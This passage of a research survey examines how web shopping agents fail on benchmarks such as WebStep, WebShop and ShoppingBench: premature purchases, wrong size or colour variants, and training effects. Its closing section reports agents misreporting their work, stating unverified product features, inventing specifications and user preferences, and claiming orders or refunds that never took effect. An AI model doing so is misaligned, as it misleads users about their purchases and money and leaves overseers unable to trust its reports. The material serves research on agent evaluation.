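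The rule also guards against correct choices made by luck. An agent that never applied the price limit may happen to choose a jacket under $80, but on another day it would choose one that costs too much. Sometimes the correct answer depends on the control. One WebArena-Pro task asks for the fastest flight and says that, in a tie, the agent should choose the first one shown after sorting by "Fastest".

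For a single purchase, the case for an exact match is weaker. The effect of an inexact filter depends on what the user asked for, as the invented request shows:

| Price filter, when the limit is $80 | Any suitable jacket | The cheapest suitable jacket | A list of all suitable jackets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too narrow: $50 to $75 | price is acceptable | may be missing from the results | incomplete |
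| Too wide: under $100 | agent must check the price | agent can sort by price and check each jacket | includes jackets that cost too much |
| Exact: under $80 | price is acceptable | agent can sort by price and check the other constraints | complete on price |

When any suitable jacket will do, a filter that is too narrow causes a problem only if the agent finds nothing and reports that the shop has no such jacket. If the filter is too wide, the agent can correct for this by checking the price on the product page.

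The product page is also better evidence than the filter for some constraints, such as navy when a shop's filter offers only "Blue". A shop might offer only preset price bands, such as $50 to $100, which can't match "under $80", and the exact-match rule has no exception for this.

The judge makes an exception when all items are visible and accepts a choice based on the items themselves. An agent that opens a jacket's page and confirms all five constraints has evidence at least as good, but it can still fail because its earlier price filter was $5 too low. An agent can also pass without choosing a jacket if it sets every filter correctly and finds nothing.

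Requiring an exact match therefore makes sense for tasks that ask for a filtered list, but is too strict for tasks that ask for one suitable product. This affects how to read the 57.7% for Operator. The people who sorted its errors counted a missing filter as an error when the task required one. Some of those runs may have ended on an item that a user would have accepted, but the percentage doesn't show how many.

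Other benchmarks score filtering differently. DeepShop's judge checks whether the final results satisfy the filter conditions. WebStep decides success from the final state of the site, such as which product is in the cart, and records the use of filters separately. WebArena-Pro has separate criteria for actions, such as filtering, and for outcomes, and a run must meet all the criteria for its task. However, a language model can still accept a solution that doesn't follow the expected path.

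Scoring outcome and process separately shows when an agent reached the right product by a poor route, but process is harder to judge. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), two people labelled each of 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B for both outcome and process. The study's automatic judge agreed with the human labels less often on process than on outcome, which the researchers attribute to process being more subjective.

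## Choosing a product before opening the evidence

Even when the agent sets every filter correctly, several of the remaining jackets may look the same on their result cards. The agent then has to decide whether to buy one or open another product page first. It may miss a fact that was one click away if it buys too soon, but continuing to look takes time and money, and the agent may lose track of a jacket that was already good enough.

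### What another look is worth

Suppose the invented shop shows four jackets with identical cards: navy, hooded, $74 and available in M. Exactly one is waterproof, and only the product pages show which. An agent that buys the first jacket succeeds one time in four.

If the agent opens one page before buying, its chance doubles. With probability 1/4 it has found the waterproof jacket. Otherwise it picks one of the other three and is right one time in three. The total is 1/4 + (3/4 × 1/3) = 1/2. The same calculation works for an agent that is willing to open more pages and stops as soon as it finds the waterproof jacket:

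| Most pages the agent will open | Chance of buying the waterproof jacket | Pages opened on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 2 | 75% | 1.75 |
| 3 | 100% | 2.25 |

If the agent knows that one of the four jackets is waterproof, opening three pages is enough, because ruling out three jackets leaves only one candidate. In a real shop, though, there may be no waterproof jacket among the four. If each jacket independently had a 25% chance of being waterproof, the fourth would still have a 25% chance after the first three were ruled out, and the agent would have to open that page too.

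Whether an agent should open another page depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a wrong jacket costs the user $20 in postage and trouble. With *n* unopened jackets, one of them waterproof, opening one more page raises the chance of success from 1/*n* to 2/*n*. That page is worth $20/*n*, or $5 with four jackets left, $6.67 with three and $10 with two. Each unsuitable jacket makes the next look more valuable, so an agent that thinks only one page ahead can stop too early. If there were four jackets and opening a page cost $6, the first look would cost more than it was worth by itself. But opening pages until the agent knew which jacket was waterproof would cost $13.50 on average and save the user $15.

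Real costs are far lower. In the WebMall tests described earlier, a GPT-5.4 agent spent about 1.6 cents per step, so opening a page, scrolling through it and going back costs perhaps five cents. An agent that buys the first jacket without opening its page therefore saves almost nothing.

*Paying to Know* (2026) applies a similar rule to facts that cost money. It proposes markets in which shopping agents buy verified product information. The agent estimates what each available fact is worth, buys the most cost-effective one, and stops when the next fact is worth less than its price. The hard part is getting the agent to judge its own uncertainty accurately. An agent that treats "ready for wet weather" as proof that a product is waterproof will assign no value to opening the specification table.

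*AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes an experiment by Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University on how inspection costs affect what models look at. Eight language models chose between coffee products in a simulated shop, where they had to request each fact separately. With a vaguely worded goal and free inspection, the models chose the lowest price per unit of weight in 89% of sessions. When each inspection carried a simulated cost of $10, they did so in only 29%. When the goal specifically asked for the lowest price per weight, adding the cost lowered the rate only from 94% to 83%.

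With the vague goal and the $10 cost, the models often didn't request the package weight, which they needed to work out a unit price. They also tended to skip the cents, which the shop listed separately from the dollars. When Wadi and Ma repeated part of the test with the price in a single field, the models sometimes still left out the weight.

Some of this skipping may have been sensible, since $10 is more than most people could save on a bag of coffee. The difference between the two goals is more informative, because a clear criterion kept the models checking even when checking was expensive. An agent may likewise be more likely to skip the specification table when asked for "something good in the rain" than when asked for a waterproof jacket. The experiment doesn't show that cost explains early purchases on ordinary websites, where opening a page costs an agent a few cents.

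### How WebStep records what an agent has seen

WebStep, the benchmark by Chung and colleagues, is designed to create the four-jacket problem. Its 1,800 tasks, 180 per site, cover email, calendars, team chat, shopping, food delivery, holiday accommodation, housing, programming questions, code hosting and job networking.

For each task, a program fills in a template such as "Find the one with [attribute] and add it to your cart" and generates the site's contents so that exactly one item meets all the conditions. Many tasks also include *hard negatives*, wrong items that match the right one on the results page, for instance in title, price and category. They differ from it only in something shown on the detail page, such as the seller or delivery policy. The three non-waterproof jackets above are hard negatives. The remaining items are random filler that an agent can easily rule out.

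Each site has a hidden model that lists which attributes appear on which kind of page, and the record of what the agent has seen comes from this model. On the shopping site, 12 attributes appear on the result cards and another 12 only on product pages. When an agent clicks, the software updates the model and redraws the page from it. It also records the event, such as "opened product 39", in a log that the agent never sees.

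Chung and colleagues calculate three measures from the log, in addition to overall success:

- *Exploration success*: the last item the agent opened before its first commit action was the right one.
- *Execution success*: the share of runs with exploration success in which the agent went on to complete the task correctly.
- *Information coverage*: the number of task-relevant facts revealed by the time of the first commit action, divided by the number of such facts in the task.

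Overall success is the product of the first two. For the Claude agent, 91.0% × 93.7% gives 85.3%.

The six agents include three small models built for operating screens: Microsoft's Fara-7B, ByteDance's UI-TARS-1.5-7B and Alibaba's GUI-Owl-1.5-8B. The other three run on larger general models. Each had at most 50 turns per task. All figures except the last column are percentages:

| Agent | Overall success | Exploration success | Execution success | Information coverage | Interface actions per run |
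|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.3 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.7 | 89.4 | 92.4 | 96.8 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 58.2 | 66.3 | 86.7 | 89.1 | 22.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1 | 49.2 | 73.9 | 80.3 | 35.0 |
| Fara-7B | 35.7 | 47.3 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4 | 43.3 | 78.6 | 79.5 | 28.3 |

The three small agents have nearly the same overall success rate but behave differently. UI-TARS found the right item most often of the three and took the most actions. Fara took far fewer actions and had the lowest coverage of all six agents, which suggests it tends to act on less evidence. The Claude agent had an advantage apart from its model, because it received a list of each page's interactive elements while the others worked from screenshots alone.

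Exploration success includes lucky guesses. An agent that opened one of the four jackets at random and bought it would score 25% without comparing anything. Coverage depends on which pages the agent opened, so an agent can get credit for a line of the specification table that it never scrolled to. The overall success rates are slightly high because Chung and colleagues count a run as successful if the agent reached the right item with enough information but did not take the final action. They chose this rule partly because Fara is trained to stop before it enters payment details.

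On the shopping site, the Claude agent failed 31 of 180 tasks, but it had already found the right product in 29 of those. UI-TARS failed 150, and it had not found the right product in 144 of them. Choosing the wrong product was therefore mainly a problem for the small, weaker agents, while the strong ones mostly went wrong at later steps, such as setting options or checking out.

### Finding the point where a run stopped too early

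A run that ends with the wrong jacket in the cart may have gone wrong at any of several steps. To find the decisive one, Chung and colleagues compare, as described earlier, what each agent did after the last state shared by the failed run and a successful one.

Suppose two agents have searched for jackets and opened the page of the first one, which is only water-repellent. One agent goes back, opens the second jacket's page and eventually buys the right one. The other presses Buy on the first jacket. The second run contains a *premature commit*, because the agent skipped the actions that the successful agent took from that point on.

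If the successful agent commits at that point and the failing one carries on, the error is a *delayed commit*. If neither commits but they take different actions, it is a *wrong branch*, as when the agent clicked a "TypeScript" label instead of the language filter.

For all six agents, the steps most often missing before a premature commit were opening items and moving between pages. The agents had usually found a list of candidates but failed to examine it. Searches were missing in only 1% to 3% of premature commits by the Claude and GPT-5.4 agents, but in 10% to 16% of those by the three small agents, which sometimes acted before looking for candidates. These percentages do not measure how often the agents committed prematurely.

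The method also needs a successful run for comparison, so it can't diagnose a task that every agent failed. And the successful run may include unnecessary steps. If the agent opened two irrelevant pages before finding the right jacket, the method counts opening them as steps that the failed run skipped.

Hard negatives are another way to detect unexamined choices. If an agent doesn't open the pages it needs to compare, its success should fall as the number of lookalikes rises. The next table gives exploration success for tasks with one, two and three hard negatives. The last row shows the calculated success of an imaginary agent that always finds the group of lookalikes and then picks one at random.

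| Agent | 1 hard negative | 2 hard negatives | 3 hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 90.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.6% | 87.9% | 83.5% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 78.2% | 65.2% | 51.4% |
| Fara-7B | 64.1% | 41.9% | 32.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 53.8% | 45.6% | 37.3% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 43.6% | 34.5% | 32.3% |
| Random choice | 50% | 33% | 25% |

All six agents did worse as lookalikes were added, but the two strongest lost only about a tenth of their success when the number of lookalikes rose from one to three. The small agents did only slightly better than choosing at random, which is roughly the result they would get if they often took the first plausible item. This does not prove that they were guessing, because some of their failures came from never reaching the right list and some of their successes came from real checks.

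In one run, for example, UI-TARS was asked to search for women's dresses, find the one with a two-year warranty and add it to the cart. It opened a cocktail dress from the results, added it to the cart without scrolling down to check the warranty, and declared the task done. In its reasoning, it wrote that the dress "comes with a two-year warranty", although it had never seen the warranty line. The dress was a hard negative, a wrong product that closely resembles the right one.

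Even on the right kind of page, the agent could still miss the warranty line, because the Add to Cart button came into view first. The agent's own account is also poor evidence that it checked, because its reasoning log would contain the warranty claim whether or not it had scrolled down.

Agents also stop early when the task is to find information. *GTA*, the benchmark of tasks that span several pages or sites, includes an analysis of 100 randomly chosen failures by agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In 40% of them, the agent answered after finding only part of the evidence, and this was especially common when it had to add up or compare numbers. One task asks for the combined price of two pairs of football boots and which pair has the higher customer rating. An agent that has opened only one product page has a price and a rating, and can mistake these for enough evidence to answer.

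In 90% of the failures the agent did not reach every page it needed, in 40% it stopped too early, and in 40% it relied too much on the search box. These categories overlap, but at least 50 of the 100 runs missed a page without stopping early, so giving up too soon was not the main problem. Agents also followed irrelevant links and got stuck in loops. The benchmark has no purchases, so its rate of early stopping can't be used to estimate how often shopping agents buy too early. Some of the failures may not be real, because human checkers confirmed only 87% of a sample of the reference answers.

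### Possible causes in training

Shen and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 3 12B, on WebArena tasks with a limit of 5, 10 or 20 actions per attempt. After each round, the model learned only from its successful attempts. The agent with the five-action limit improved quickly and then got worse with further training. In later tests it often stopped too early, even though it could take many more actions.

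One possible reason is that an agent with time to open only one of the four jackets' pages will still sometimes buy the right jacket. Training only on successes would discard the wrong purchases and keep the lucky ones, so the model would learn only from quick purchases that turned out well.

Longer limits caused a different problem. With 20 actions, the agent at first learned to associate going back and trying random links with success, because these actions appeared in attempts that happened to work. In a larger experiment, Shen and colleagues trained one agent with a fixed limit of 10 actions and another with a fixed limit of 30, and tested them on 427 tasks across 13 domains. The 10-action agent kept shortening its runs during training and reached 59% success. The 30-action agent began to explore aimlessly and reached 45%, lower than the untrained model's 56%. An agent whose limit rose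 gradually from 10 to 30 did best, at 65%.

On Amazon, however, the agent trained with at most 10 actions succeeded on 74% of tasks, compared with 48% for the agent with the rising limit and 42% for the one allowed 30 actions. Each domain had only around 30 tasks, but the difference is large. Shen and colleagues found that the agent with the rising limit sometimes searched the web or consulted other sites instead of using the built-in filters.

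More steps also can't help an agent that ignores what it has found. When asked for a code project from 2022, the agent with the rising limit found one from 2021, wrote that the project did not meet the criteria, and submitted it anyway.

The training examples are another likely cause. *Clearing the Fog* examines the demonstrations commonly used to train agents for WebShop, the simulated shop. Only 0.1% of the actions in them go to the next page of results, back to the previous page or to the start. Multiplying the average run length by the share of actions that open a product page gives about one product opened per run. The recorded runs therefore go almost straight to the purchase, though the demonstrators may have compared products in ways the recordings don't show.

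An eight-billion-parameter Llama model trained on these demonstrations never went back or moved to the next page during the test. It opened one product per run on average, so in practice it bought the first product it opened. Further training by trial and error barely changed this, and exploratory actions made up between 0.1% and 1% of all actions under the three methods tested. A model that never goes back can't learn from training that going back sometimes helps. Reinforcement learning had also shortened exploration in the original WebShop study.

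*Clearing the Fog* tests this explanation by training an agent on new demonstrations that include searching, backtracking and notes. The agent scored an average of 0.72 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for one trained on the old demonstrations and given the same later training. This suggests that the demonstrations matter, but GPT-4o wrote the new ones, and they may differ from the old ones in other ways that help.

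There is less evidence that rewarding speed causes early purchases. To choose its demonstrations, *Clearing the Fog* uses a score that falls with every step:

score = task reward − (number of steps × penalty)

A large penalty could favour an agent that buys the first jacket over one that checks three. In this study, though, selecting demonstrations partly by this score raised the final result from 0.70 to 0.72. The selection also removed unsuccessful runs, so the effect of the penalty alone is unknown. The demonstrations came from a model that already explored widely, and a penalty may do more harm to a model that barely explores.

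Partial credit may also lead agents to buy too early. WebShop gives some reward for a product that meets only some of the conditions. The prompt used to create the new demonstrations encourages the model to use this by going back to the best product it has found and buying it when it is about to run out of steps. This is a good strategy for the benchmark, but a user who needs a waterproof jacket may prefer buying nothing to buying one that has the right color and a hood but leaks. Neither study tests whether partial credit makes agents buy too early, or whether agents rush when they know their steps are limited.

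### Looking too long, and stopping early for good reason

Some agents fail because they don't stop when they should. When GPT-5.4 committed late in WebStep, it spent most of the extra steps opening more items (64%) and searching again (32%). For GUI-Owl and Fara, the most reported activity was moving between pages (48%). An agent that has already found the right waterproof jacket gains little from opening a fifth page, and it may run out of turns or end up on the wrong product.

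A thorough run can include some of this waste. Chung and colleagues contrast the dress case with another run by UI-TARS, in which the agent had to find a camping product weighing 0.3 pounds. The first product it opened matched, but it checked the other two, at 2.5 and 3.8 pounds, before returning to the first and adding it to the cart. The agent confirmed that only one product matched, but the extra checks could not have improved the purchase. They would have been useful if the user had asked for the lightest product.

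*Clearing the Fog* compares its exploring agent with an older agent on 198 WebShop tasks. On the 80 tasks where the older agent had a perfect score, the exploring agent averaged 0.89. On the 44 where the older agent scored below 0.5, exploring raised the average from 0.23 to 0.45. The study concludes that exploration helps on hard tasks and lowers scores on easy ones. That is plausible, but the comparison exaggerates both effects because it defines "easy" and "hard" by the older agent's own scores. The exploring agent can't beat a perfect score, and almost any change helps on tasks where the older agent did badly. Across all 198 tasks, the average score rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, while the average run grew from 4.1 to 5.4 actions.

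A short run doesn't prove that an agent stopped too early. In one WebStep task, a sender has written several similar emails, and the agent has to star the one that mentions a particular project code. GPT-5.4 searched for the sender's name, opened messages in three threads and starred the right one after 14 recorded actions. UI-TARS searched for the project code and finished in three actions. If the search covers the text of the emails, the result is good evidence that the email contains the code, and the agent doesn't need to open the others.

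For another task of this kind, the benchmark's reference solution takes seven actions, including opening two wrong emails. UI-TARS needed three actions and Fara needed four. Chung and colleagues say both agents acted without sufficient information, but their coverage measure gives credit for a search of this type. The shortcut can be unsound, depending on what the search box checks. For example, a shop search for "waterproof" that matches any word in a description could return a jacket described as "not waterproof".

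A long run does not show that an agent was careful. Asked to find a fiction book with the material "Leather", Fara opened three products, went back twice and then added the wrong one to the cart. The reference solution takes three actions: search, open the right product and add it to the cart. Across the whole benchmark, the Claude agent took the fewest actions per run and succeeded most often, while UI-TARS took more than twice as many and failed most of its tasks.

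## Buying the right product in the wrong size, colour or quantity

An agent can find a jacket that meets all five constraints and still order the wrong size or colour, because the order uses whatever options are selected when the agent presses Buy. Such errors matter more as agents get better at searching. On WebStep's shopping site, most of the Claude agent's failures came after it had found the right product.

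### How options differ from attributes

Besides reading attributes such as waterproofing, which it cannot change, the agent has to select options such as size. Many product pages open with one version, the *default variant*, already selected, and the shop sells that version unless the buyer chooses another.

Suppose the invented shop has a waterproof, hooded jacket that comes in M and in navy, and its page opens on a black one in L:

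| Agent's action | Size | Colour | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the page | L | black | $74 |
| Clicks "M" | M | black | $74 |
| Clicks "Navy" | M | navy | $84 |

When the page opens, the jacket seems to meet the whole request: it is waterproof and hooded, it comes in M and navy, and the price shown is under $80. An agent that buys at this point gets a black jacket in L. If it first selects M and navy, it gets the right version but pays $84, unless it checks the price again after the last click. It may then have to reject the jacket.

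Quantity works the same way when a shop offers a single item and a pack of two as versions of one product. In each case the agent has to distinguish the available options from the ones it has selected, and check that each click took effect.

A skipped option can also go unnoticed. If the page had opened with M and navy already selected, an agent that ignored the selectors would still have bought the right version, so a correct purchase doesn't show that the agent set the size or colour.

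### The error in WebShop

Researchers measured this problem in WebShop, a simulated shop that Yao and colleagues released in 2022. The shop contains 1.18 million products from Amazon, with more than 840,000 different options between them. Paid workers wrote 12,087 shopping instructions, each describing a product and the options to choose.

The shop has four types of page: a search page, a results page, a product page, and detail pages with the description and other information. The agent types a query on the search page, but everywhere else it can only click. It can open a product, move between pages of results, select an option, open a detail page, go back, or buy. Selecting an option leaves the agent on the product page, and pressing Buy ends the run. There is no cart or order summary where it could notice a wrong size.

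The agents in this study were small and predated today's language-model agents. One model, BART, wrote the search queries, and another, BERT, scored each available button based on the instruction and the current page. Neither wrote out any reasoning. Yao and colleagues first used *imitation learning*, training the agent to copy 1,012 recorded human shopping runs. They then used *reinforcement learning* to further train the part that chooses actions, which practised in the shop and learned from the score of each purchase.

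They compared the agents with people on 500 instructions. The "experts" were the seven best of 13 trained workers. The option score is the average share of the requested options that the buyer selected, out of 100:

| | Human experts | Agent after imitation | Agent after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option score | 73.9 | 45.2 | 38.9 |
| Average pages visited in a run | 11.3 | 9.4 | 4.8 |
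| Overall score | 82.1 | 59.9 | 62.4 |
| Fully correct purchases | 59.6% | 29.1% | 28.7% |

The experts beat the agents on product type, attributes, options and price, with the largest lead on options. The experts' score of 73.9 understates what people can do, because their results varied widely and the automatic scorer, which looked for matching words, missed some correct choices. Less careful workers made the same kind of mistake as the agents by buying the first item they opened because its title looked right, even though it often lacked the requested options.

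Reinforcement learning halved the length of the agent's runs. The scores for attributes, product type and price rose, but the option score fell. Because WebShop gives partial credit, the agent could raise its overall score by choosing better products even while setting options such as size and colour less well. The share of fully correct purchases did not improve. Yao and colleagues describe the retrained agent as greedier and less inclined to explore. Setting an option takes at least one extra click, and an agent that has learned to buy quickly is likely to skip some of those clicks.

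One instruction asked for white blackout shades, 66 inches wide and 66 inches high, that were easy to install. A person and the retrained agent handled it as follows:

| Step | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | searches for white shades, with the measurements in words | searches for white blackout shades, with the measurements in words |
| 2 | opens a product | opens a product |
| 3 | goes back to the search page | presses Buy |
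| 4 | searches for "66 x 66 blackout shades" | |
| 5 | opens a different product | |
| 6 | selects the 66 by 66 inch size | |
| 7 | selects the white version | |
| 8 | presses Buy | |

The person scored 1.0 and the agent 0.2. The agent did not select any options, but under WebShop's formula that alone would not have brought its score so low, so it had probably chosen a poor product as well.

The agents also struggled to recognise some options. The shop listed the size of these shades as 66"w x 66"h. In another task, the user wanted a pillow cover in "gingko light", and the matching option was "nudes (gingko light)". Part of the agents' low option score may therefore come from failing to match such labels to the request rather than from skipping the selection step.

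To find out how much of the failure came from searching, Yao and colleagues wrote a program that could see the hidden answers. For each query, it tried every product in the results with every combination of options and kept the best. When it searched with the user's exact words, it made a fully correct purchase in 85.4% of tasks, compared with 9.6% for a simple rule that used the same words and bought the first result without selecting any options. A suitable product was therefore usually in the search results, and most failures came after the search. The test doesn't separate choosing the wrong product from choosing the wrong options.

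The drop in option scores also appeared on real shopping sites. Yao and colleagues ran the agents on 100 instructions on Amazon and eBay, with software that simulated the option clicks and the purchase. Reinforcement learning lowered the option score from 53.7 to 47.0 on Amazon and from 52.3 to 39.5 on eBay, while the attribute score rose on both. On Amazon, the retrained agent's option score was only nine points higher than the 38.0 scored by the rule that never selects an option, perhaps because the default was sometimes the version the user wanted.

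An agent can also set one option and overlook another requirement. Given the blackout-shades request on Amazon, the imitation-trained agent opened a product whose title listed the size as 36 by 72 inches, selected white and pressed Buy.

### The same error in language-model agents

Larger models can reason about what an instruction requires, but they still sometimes buy the default options. In *HIPLAN*, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested a planning method on 200 WebShop tasks with two open models, Mixtral-8x22B and LLaMA-3.3-70B. Their prompt divides shopping into five stages: searching, browsing the results, evaluating a product, selecting its options and buying. At every step, the model also writes itself a hint about what it still has to do in the current stage.

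The agents made fully correct purchases in 36% and 40% of tasks. In one failure, the user asked for a 6.76 fl oz product, but the agent skipped the option stage and bought the default size. The plan included that stage, but this was evidently not enough to make the agent carry it out. In other runs, agents bought products without reading the details and missed requirements such as "lace closure", which no selector could have fixed. Li and colleagues describe these cases but don't count them.

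*Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the failures of an agent that ran on GPT-4.1 mini and received notes another model had drawn from earlier runs. In one round of 100 WebShop tasks, the agent failed 62. In half of the failures, it bought broadly the right kind of item in the wrong size, colour or quantity. It ran out of steps in 27% of the failures and bought something from the wrong category in 15%. In the remaining 8%, it bought an item from the right category that got little else right.

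The figure of one half is best read as an upper estimate for wrong options. The group names, such as "partial-mid attribute mismatch", suggest that Zhu and colleagues sorted the purchases by how much of the request they matched, so a purchase with the right size but the wrong material could fall into the same group as one with the wrong size.

Zhu and colleagues think this error shows a limit of written notes. A note can explain how the shop works, but choosing correctly from the selectors on a particular page takes skill, which they think reinforcement learning is better suited to teach. In the WebShop experiment, however, reinforcement learning made the agent worse at choosing these options. That agent was far smaller, though, and its training gave credit for partly correct purchases, so a larger model with a stricter reward might do better.

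The notes did help with another difficulty on the product page. In a task to buy yellow pillow covers, several versions of the agent found the right product and opened its "Features" tab to check the details. The Buy button doesn't work from that tab. Agents with only one type of note kept pressing it until they had used all 15 steps. The agent with all four types pressed it once, then returned to the main product page, where the selectors and the working Buy button are, and completed the purchase.

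Newer models show a different mix of errors. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that analyses an agent's failed runs and rewrites the software around the model, including its prompts and tools. On 100 WebShop tasks, the system raised the success rate from 60% to 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 55% to 73% with GPT-5.4. These figures overstate performance because a task counted as solved if either of two attempts succeeded, and the system had tuned the software on the same tasks.

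Early in the process, many runs failed because the agent kept rewording its search or paging through results. Once the system had reduced those loops, the remaining failures fell into four groups:

| Group | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Wrong product | 46% |
| Moving back and forth between results pages | 21% |
| Mismatched colour | 17% |
| Unchecked detail, such as size or sleeve length | 17% |

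Wrong options could account for most of the last two groups, or about a third of the failures. But the last group mixes options with attributes, since a buyer can usually select a size but not a sleeve length. The colour group also includes agents that were too strict, for instance by treating "wine" and "red" as incompatible. Such an agent may reject a suitable product, which is the opposite error to accepting the page's default colour. A colour-matching tool added to the system fixed none of the tasks it was meant to fix.

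The two studies group failures too differently to show that wrong options fell from half of all failures to a third as models improved. Zhu and colleagues seem to have classified purchases by their score, while Chen and colleagues looked for the cause, so some of Chen's "wrong product" cases might have counted as partly correct in Zhu's study.

### Near misses in ShoppingBench

*ShoppingBench* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses another simulated shop, with over 2.5 million products from the online retailer Lazada. Its agents call tools that search the shop or return a product's details, instead of operating a product page, and finish by recommending a product by its identification number. An agent therefore can't buy a default variant by mistake, but it can recommend a product that doesn't come in the version the user wants.

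On the simplest tasks, which ask for one product, GPT-4.1 recommended a fully correct item 59.6% of the time. Its recommendations averaged 83.6 out of 100 for how closely they matched the target, so many failures were near misses. Wang and colleagues also examined 60 failed GPT-4.1 runs from across the benchmark by hand and sorted the failures into five groups. The largest group was missing or mismatched product attributes. This benchmark counts size and colour as attributes, while WebShop scores them separately from other attributes. The other groups were missing products, broken budget or voucher conditions, factual errors and faults in the scoring.

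In one near miss, the user wanted men's casual sandals in size EU 43 and a colour named "twist". The agent searched for men's sandals and requested the details of all ten results. It noticed that none mentioned "twist", so it recommended a black pair in the right size as a neutral alternative. The shop had a suitable pair in "twist", but the agent hadn't searched for the colour or looked at a second page of results.

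Wang and colleagues also compared successful and failed runs. Using Pearson's correlation coefficient, they found that the more often an agent requested product details, the more likely it was to succeed. This fits the idea that agents fail because they don't look closely enough, but it doesn't prove that looking at more details causes success.

A good search could lead to both more requests for product details and more correct purchases. If a search returns several promising sandals, the agent has a reason to request their details and a good chance of finding the right pair. If it returns nothing relevant, the agent has little to inspect and will probably fail. Making it read the details of more unsuitable sandals would not make it more likely to succeed.

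Giving up early could have a similar effect. In a task that called for four knitting products from one shop, the agent found three, recommended them and stopped. A run like this probably contains fewer requests for details because the agent never reached the fourth product, so the low count would be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

An experiment could settle the question by giving the same agent the same tasks twice, once with a rule requiring it to read a product's details before recommending it and once without. If success rose under the rule, the extra reading would be the likely reason. In an ordinary shop, however, the agent would still have to set the size and colour after reading the page, and ShoppingBench cannot test that step because it has no selectors.

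## Reporting facts the agent did not see

A user who receives the wrong jacket can return it, and one who knows that an order failed can place it again. The user may only find out in time if the agent's final message is accurate. That message can be wrong in four main ways, shown here with the jacket request:

| Kind of false report | What the agent tells the user | What the agent had observed |
|---|---|---|
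| Unchecked property | "The jacket is waterproof." | the words "rain jacket" in a title, but no specification table |
| Action without effect | "I ordered the jacket in M." | a page asking for a delivery address after it pressed Buy |
| Claim about the whole shop | "This is the cheapest suitable jacket." | ten of the fifty results, in no particular order |
| Misstated evidence | "The jacket is waterproof." | a specification row reading "Water-repellent" |

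"The jacket is waterproof" appears twice because the user can't tell from the message whether the agent skipped the specification table or misread it.

An agent's report can be true even when nothing the agent saw supports it. If the agent says a rain jacket is waterproof without having seen any evidence, and the jacket happens to be waterproof, the user gets a suitable product even though the agent had no good grounds for its statement. A report can also be false despite supporting evidence, for instance when a shop's page shows a confirmation for an order that its server never recorded.

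### Properties the agent did not confirm

*Shopping Companion* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) counted errors of this kind among agents that recommend products from the online retailer Lazada. The agent sees titles, prices and sellers in search results, and makes a separate request to see a product's detailed attributes. It also has to find the user's preferences in a long history of conversations. Half the tasks ask for one product, and the other half ask for a bundle that qualifies for a voucher.

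An agent running on GPT-5, a 2025 model, attempted 200 tasks and failed 69. Yu and colleagues had a language model analyse each failed run and group the causes:

| Main error | Failed runs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified attributes | 27 (39.1%) | the agent asserted features that the product details did not confirm |
| Different shops | 11 (15.9%) | it combined products from several shops under a voucher for one shop |
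| Too many products | 9 (13.0%) | it recommended several products when the task required one |
| Product or source errors | 8 (11.6%) | it invented specifications or prices, or attached them to the wrong product |
| Invented preferences | 7 (10.1%) | it attributed wishes to the user without reading the full conversation |
| Too few tool calls | 7 (10.1%) | it made recommendations without gathering the evidence |

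Unverified attributes, source errors and invented preferences together account for 42 of the 69 failures, or 61%. In all three groups, the agent presented as fact something it had not confirmed.

The unverified attributes usually came from product titles. In one case, a user with a toddler and a cat wanted a lizard repellent. The agent opened a product's details, which listed only "With Lights", "Portable" and "Eco-Friendly". It then recommended the product as an ultrasonic device completely safe for people and pets. The agent inferred from the title that the device was ultrasonic, which may well be true. But a seller's title is weak evidence of safety, and the agent did not tell the user that the details did not mention safety.

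Opening the product page was therefore not enough. The agent also had to notice that the page didn't contain the fact it needed.

An unverified attribute can be hard to tell from an invented one. In a task that called for a solar inverter, the agent described a 3-kilowatt model with 24-volt battery input, gave its price, and presented the specifications as verified. None of these details appeared in the product information it had opened. Yu and colleagues classify this as a source error, but they trace the specifications to titles in the search results, as they do for the lizard repellent.

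An agent can invent a user preference before it looks at any product, which can lead to a bad purchase. In one run, an agent searched the user's past conversations and got back isolated sentences, including an earlier assistant's remark that some products were made by ZOERAX. The agent reported that the user preferred ZOERAX without opening the conversation to check whether the user had agreed. In the jacket task, an agent might search only one brand because the user had once asked about it.

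These counts come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents make unchecked claims. If an agent infers from a title that a jacket is waterproof and happens to be right, the run can succeed and the claim isn't counted.

Lyu and colleagues tested web agents and two "deep research" systems, which search the web for several minutes and write a report with links. They asked OpenAI's deep research system about the return policy for a women's vintage floral maxi dress on Amazon in navy, size Medium. The system recommended a dress and wrongly listed its size as Medium, when the linked page offered only Large and XX-Large. It also explained the return process using links to a site other than Amazon.

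Unlike web agents, deep research systems don't provide screenshots of their runs, so Lyu and colleagues could check the linked page but not what the system had read. The system may have assumed that the dress came in Medium, or misread the list of sizes. Stock can also change between a system's visit and a later check. Lyu and colleagues tested these systems on only 30 requests, so the case shows that the error happens but not how common it is.

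### Actions that did not take effect

An agent can also report that it did something when it only tried to. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of risky behaviour by agents, uses the term "state false report" for cases where the software returns a failure, an incomplete result or an unknown outcome and the agent reports success. In one of its examples, the agent tells the user that it has submitted an order that is still a draft.

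Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured how often this happens in simulated customer service. The agents handled airline, retail and telecom requests by calling software tools, and Advani compared their closing messages with the resulting database. In one example, an agent told a customer that it had changed a reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained neither change.

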